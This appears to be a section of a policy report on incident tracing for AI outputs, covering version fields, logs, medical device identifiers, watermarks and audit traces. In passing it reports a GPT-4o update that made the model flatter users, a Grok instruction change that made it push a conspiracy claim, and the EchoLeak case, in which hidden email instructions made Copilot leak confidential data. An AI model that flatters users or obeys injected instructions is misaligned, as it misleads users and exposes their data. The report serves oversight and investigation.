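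Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted treatment approval shows how informative routine records can be. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the figure to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers thus approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These records concern a different kind of system and don't test the source attributes. Comparable data on a sepsis alert, however, would let a committee check a vendor's claims against what happened in its own wards.

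ONC should also have decided in advance how long to wait and what level of use would justify keeping the requirement. Without such a standard, its officials could treat a lack of published studies as failure, while supporters could always say it was too early to judge. The repeal makes such data harder to obtain because it ends developers' annual plans for real-world testing and limits the results they report mainly to those on data-exchange features, according to Gayed.

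Researchers could use the end of the mandate to study voluntary disclosure, by saving the attributes of common tools before 28 December and checking a year later which vendors still publish them. If unravelling works in this market, vendors with good results should keep disclosing, and hospitals should start to distrust those that stop. If most of the disclosures disappear and hospitals buy the same tools as before, that would suggest that few committees relied on them.

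## Auditing and incident tracing: evidence from incident records and cases

ONC judged the source attributes by whether people used them to choose and run clinical tools. Investigators need different data, specific to individual outputs. If a family doctor finds that an AI-drafted discharge note leaves out a patient's blood thinner, someone has to work out why and then find the other notes with the same fault.

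### What tracing needs

To trace from the note back to the cause, an investigator first needs an identifier on the note that also appears in the logs of whoever ran the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give a working example in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*: users who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. To explain the omission, those logs must also record what the model received, what it produced and what the surrounding software did.

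Tracing forward to the other affected notes depends mainly on the version field, which must change whenever the system's behaviour might change. A model's name often stays the same when its behaviour changes. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, after which it raised alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A search for either name would have returned answers from before and after the change. A build number that changes with the model, the instructions or the software around them would separate the two.

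The logs also have to last until somebody notices the problem. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that six months may be too short for an attack that someone plants in an AI agent in small steps. It adds that the logging rules do not specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its stored memory or tasks it hands to other agents.

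### A faulty version at a hospital

Suppose a hospital files 2,000 AI-drafted notes a day. For nine days, the vendor's service sends 12% of requests to a faulty version that leaves some medications out of the notes. That version writes 2,160 of the 18,000 notes before anyone discovers the fault.

If the notes have no version field, staff must review all 18,000. If 80% have one, staff can pick out 1,728 affected notes immediately and set aside 12,672 from sound versions. They must still review the 3,600 notes with no version, which brings the total to 5,328. More generally, for N notes, a share c with a version field and a share p from the faulty version, the number to review is

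N × [(1 − c) + c × p]

At five minutes a note, the work would be:

| Notes with a version field | Notes to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 10,080 | 840 |
| 80% | 5,328 | 444 |
| 95% | 2,952 | 246 |
| All | 2,160 | 180 |

Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need almost 19 days without the field and less than six if 80% of notes had it. Patients would keep taking the wrong medications during the extra days.

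Staff who searched only for the faulty version number would miss about 432 affected notes among the 3,600 unmarked ones. They would miss all 2,160 affected notes if the faulty version was also the one that failed to write the field, which could easily happen if it ran on a backup service. A wrong version number is worse than a missing one because staff would assume the note was sound and not review it. If every note gave the version as "latest", the field would always be filled in, but the hospital would have to review all 18,000 notes.

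### What medical device reports contain

The FDA's MAUDE database holds reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often basic facts were missing.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices overall |
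|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure is doubtful because the paper's counts add up to only 65% of the reports, though that is still well above the overall rate. The missing dates matter most for tracing, because an investigator who knows when a manufacturer released each version can often infer from the date which one was running.

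Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues caution that the makers of these products may have been more diligent about reporting. The only two reports filed as deaths both concerned the glucose monitor, and neither report contained a reason to blame the device. In other reports, the monitor's manufacturer said it had tried to follow up with users who did not reply or refused to troubleshoot. A monitor that attached the time and its software version to each reading would have supplied some of the missing facts without the user's help.

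Most FDA-cleared AI devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The other devices may have been safe or little used. Things may also have gone wrong without anyone recognising the AI's part, which is likely when a device's output looks the same whether or not it is correct.

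Even a perfect version field would not have explained most of the events in another study of MAUDE. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that 82% of the 266 events analysed involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed, while only 11% involved faults in the device, including its algorithms. A sound model can give a wrong result from a blurred scan, so an investigator would need a record of the input. Likewise, if nobody had written the blood thinner in the clinical notes, every version of the model would have left it out of the discharge note.

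### Public AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers reports of harm, mostly from the news. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, and its fields included one for the system involved. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compared AIID's fields at the time with those of AIAAIC, a similar database, and neither had a field for the system's version.

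Nobody appears to have counted how often the entries mention an exact version in their text. Such mentions are probably rare, because many entries do not even identify the system's developer. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has reported that the developer was unknown in almost half of incidents. Many of these must be deepfakes and scams, where the output is the only evidence, so a surviving mark of origin could be especially valuable.

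The AIID's founders took aviation as their model, hoping that developers would learn from one another's failures. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 of its incidents and accept that it has fallen short of this aim, because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail. The editors invited companies to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had a response. Richards and colleagues also mention a researcher who identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. This was possible largely because of public reports by official investigators, who could obtain evidence that journalists could not.

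*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several official forms for reporting AI incidents. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents has fields for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. The OECD's framework focuses on how people were using the system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. A regulator who wants to spot that ten hospitals have the same faulty version needs the version in the first report, even if nobody yet knows the cause, but a hospital can only report the version if it has that information.

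### Unique device identifiers

Medical devices have had traceable identifiers for longer than AI outputs. The FDA issued its rule on unique device identifiers (UDIs) in 2013. A UDI has one part for the manufacturer and product, much like a model name, and another for details such as the lot number, much like a version. If one lot of catheters turns out to be faulty, a hospital that scanned each catheter's barcode into the patient's record should be able to find the affected patients with one query.

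In practice, the identifier was often not recorded anywhere beyond the package. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance* reported in 2021 that UDIs had limited effect because neither health records nor insurance claims contained them, although some large health systems had used them successfully for implants. ONC required certified record software to be able to store a UDI, but hospitals did not have to use that function. HL7's Provenance record for AI is also optional, so it could easily go unused too.

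Even where identifiers exist, they may not match the codes in other databases. A Korean study cited in *Research on the construction of a digital medical consumables asset management system* found registered UDIs for only 32.62% of 42,171 insurance claim codes. Each matched code covered 53 UDIs on average. If a manufacturer recalled one of 53 products sharing a claim code, and hospitals used them all equally often, an investigator with only that code would get a list on which about 98% of patients had a different product.

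Korea requires hospitals to document unique device identifiers for implants. Yet *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* could not determine which catheter or lot a patient had, because the research database recorded only categories such as "PD catheter". The identifier had been collected but was lost when the data moved. In the EU, hospitals must record identifiers for the highest-risk implants, but *The European Medical Device Regulation* noted in 2022 that the central database for the matching device information was late.

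These studies measure how far the identifiers reached. They do not compare the speed of recalls, or the share of patients hospitals contacted, before and after UDIs were introduced, so they leave the main benefit unproven. AI outputs are most comparable in the later steps. Software can write an identifier into a discharge note automatically, so it does not depend on staff scanning a barcode, but the identifier can still be lost when the note is transferred to the family doctor's system.

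### Watermarks in fact-checkers' investigations

The best-documented uses of provenance data in real investigations come from fact-checkers. In July 2026, while the US senator Mitch McConnell was in hospital, an image circulated that seemed to show him on life support. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) reports that a detection tool found SynthID, the watermark that Google and OpenAI share, and linked the image to OpenAI's tools. The fact-checking site Snopes also found the watermark. Screenshots would have removed a C2PA manifest, but The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* points out that the watermark had survived them.

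Days later, McConnell's office faced the opposite problem when people claimed that a newly released photograph of him with his wife was AI-generated or dated from 2023. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no sign that the picture had appeared before, and forensic experts found no evidence of AI. The absence of a watermark could not have proved the photograph was real, because many generators do not add one. A manifest signed by the camera would have been much better evidence, but only if it had survived publication.

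Watermarks often confirm what fact-checkers can learn in other ways. In May 2026 people shared an image of a huge crowd as a picture of that month's Unite the Kingdom march in Britain. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the image had a SynthID watermark and had been online since at least February. The date alone disproved the claim. The watermark also showed that the picture was not an unaltered old photograph of another crowd. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google told Full Fact that the watermark cannot distinguish a wholly generated image from a real one edited with AI.

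In each of these cases, the watermark identified the company whose tool had made or altered the picture, but not a person, and millions of people use those tools. Fact-checkers looked at the accounts that posted a doctored image of the British MP Sarah Pochin to find who was spreading it. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* describes an X account that had also shared altered versions of photographs from another MP. This kind of search leads only to an account, and connecting an image to a person would normally require the generator's logs or the platform's registration data, and usually a legal power to obtain them.

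Some checks gave no usable answer. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept asked Google's chatbot Gemini to check the picture for SynthID (*Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide*, 2026). Gemini first answered that Google's AI had altered the image, then called it an authentic photograph without mentioning SynthID, and finally answered that Google's AI had not made it. The picture was certainly doctored, since a government minister had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier with Levy Armstrong looking composed, and the White House did not dispute that it had been altered, but the tool used to alter it remained unknown.

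The Intercept could not rerun the test precisely because it had not saved the exact wording of its first question. Google, whose product was in doubt, held logs that might have resolved the case. The Intercept gave the company the files and details of its queries so that it could check those logs, but Google never explained the discrepancy.

*Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) found in July that Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file in a chat for every later file. Google fixed this within days. In October it also updated its detector after Full Fact (2026) found that it flagged five pictures posted by politicians as AI-made or AI-edited, although the politicians denied this. Google had opened a free detector to everyone that month, which also covers marked content from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (The News International's *Google opens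 SynthID detector* (2026)). A standalone tool avoids confusion caused by the chatbot, but it can still give false positives. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but advises against relying on it alone.

### How much proof a mark provides

Courts and armies need to know how much confidence a detector's positive result justifies. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, propose converting detection rates into a likelihood ratio. If a detector flags 99% of marked images and 1% of unmarked ones, a positive result is 99 times as likely for a marked image as for an unmarked one.

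How much this proves depends on how likely the investigator thought the mark was beforehand. One who thought it 50% likely that an image had the mark would now be 99% sure, but one who thought it only 1% likely would be 50% sure.

The framework suggests a minimum ratio of 10 for a court to admit the evidence. It also proposes that a military commander be 95% sure that an image is authentic before using force in a populated area. These numbers are the researchers' proposals, not legal rules. Applying the court threshold would require published error rates, because nobody can calculate the ratio without them.

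The method for combining a manifest, a watermark and a cryptographic proof of which model ran, which treats the sources as independent, is less convincing. Suppose a manifest and a watermark each score 0.7 after weighting. Alone, either gives a ratio of 2.3 (0.7 / 0.3), which fails the test for admission. Together they score 0.91 (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), for a ratio of 10.1, which passes. But one company often writes both marks with the same software, so a fault or a dishonest employee could falsify both. The second mark would then add much less evidence than the combined score implies. A failed check scores zero, so it never counts against the other evidence, although a watermark that contradicts the manifest should make a judge more doubtful.

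### Decision records for auditors

An auditor usually wants to know whether a hospital's safeguards work across thousands of notes. The final notes alone cannot show this, because a note that passed a medication check looks the same as one the software never checked.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that records its own decisions as it runs. The system decides whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether it has enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, including decisions to let a request through, a "Decision Trace" records which part of the process was responsible, the policy it applied, the evidence it consulted and the outcome. A route receipt need not include the evidence behind each decision.

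A trace of the decision to release the discharge note might record the policy (hold any note with a medication mismatch), the evidence (the draft and the source notes) and the outcome (released). If the trace also listed a mismatch, an auditor would know that the software had violated the policy. Using a month of traces, the auditor could count how often this happened and check whether it began with a particular version.

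When Zhou and colleagues withheld earlier evidence from the release decision, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, which shows that the links between safeguards matter. This result supports the design of the safeguards, but the experiment did not test whether the traces help auditors find faults faster or more often. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a system and giving one group of auditors the traces and another only the outputs.

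AI agents need still longer records, because they take many steps and read material from outside. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but not exactly why Copilot followed the instructions. An investigator trying to find out would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning where available, and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences. Even the written reasoning may be misleading, since it does not always include what determined the model's answer. A version number on Copilot's final message would have helped investigators find other exposed users, but not the email that caused the leak.

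### Privacy, and whether server logs would be enough

The records most useful for finding a cause are also the most intrusive. To write a discharge note, the model reads the patient's clinical notes, so a full log contains another copy of them. At 2,000 notes a day, a vendor would hold about 60,000 sets of patient information at any time if it kept logs for 30 days, and about 365,000 if it kept them for six months. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

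Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting incident reports while keeping complete logs for investigators who ask for them. Developers would delete the logs after an initial period unless an investigation needed them for longer, and that period would be longer where the stakes are higher. Some approved customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores no data by default. A hospital with such an agreement would protect its patients from a breach at the vendor, but it would have to keep its own logs to trace the cause of an incident.

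If the vendor's server already records which version produced each note, the hospital could ask for a list of the notes from the faulty version. Server logs stay intact when a receptionist pastes a note into a letter, and they would cover all 18,000 notes in the example, not just 80%. For a hospital that runs the tool itself and controls the logs, this is a strong argument against putting metadata on outputs, and the version field is mainly a backup.

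Relying on logs works less well when they belong to someone else. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings, and Google's silence in the Levy Armstrong case illustrates this. The relevant records may also be split between the hospital, the company that sold the tool, the company that built the model and a cloud provider. The hospital would have to match the vendor's list to its own notes, so each note would need an identifier anyway. A family doctor or pharmacist who holds a copy of a note cannot search the vendor's server. If their own system recorded the version number, they could check their patients' notes as soon as the hospital announced the fault.

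Hospitals could avoid much of the conflict with privacy by separating the two kinds of record. A short index of each note's identifier, version and time contains no clinical details, so the hospital could keep it for years. It could delete the prompts after a month or two unless somebody reported a problem. If staff discovered the missing blood thinner after six months, they could still find all 2,160 notes from the faulty version, provided they could identify that version. Without the prompts, they would probably have to test the old version again to do so, and the vendor would have to keep a working copy.
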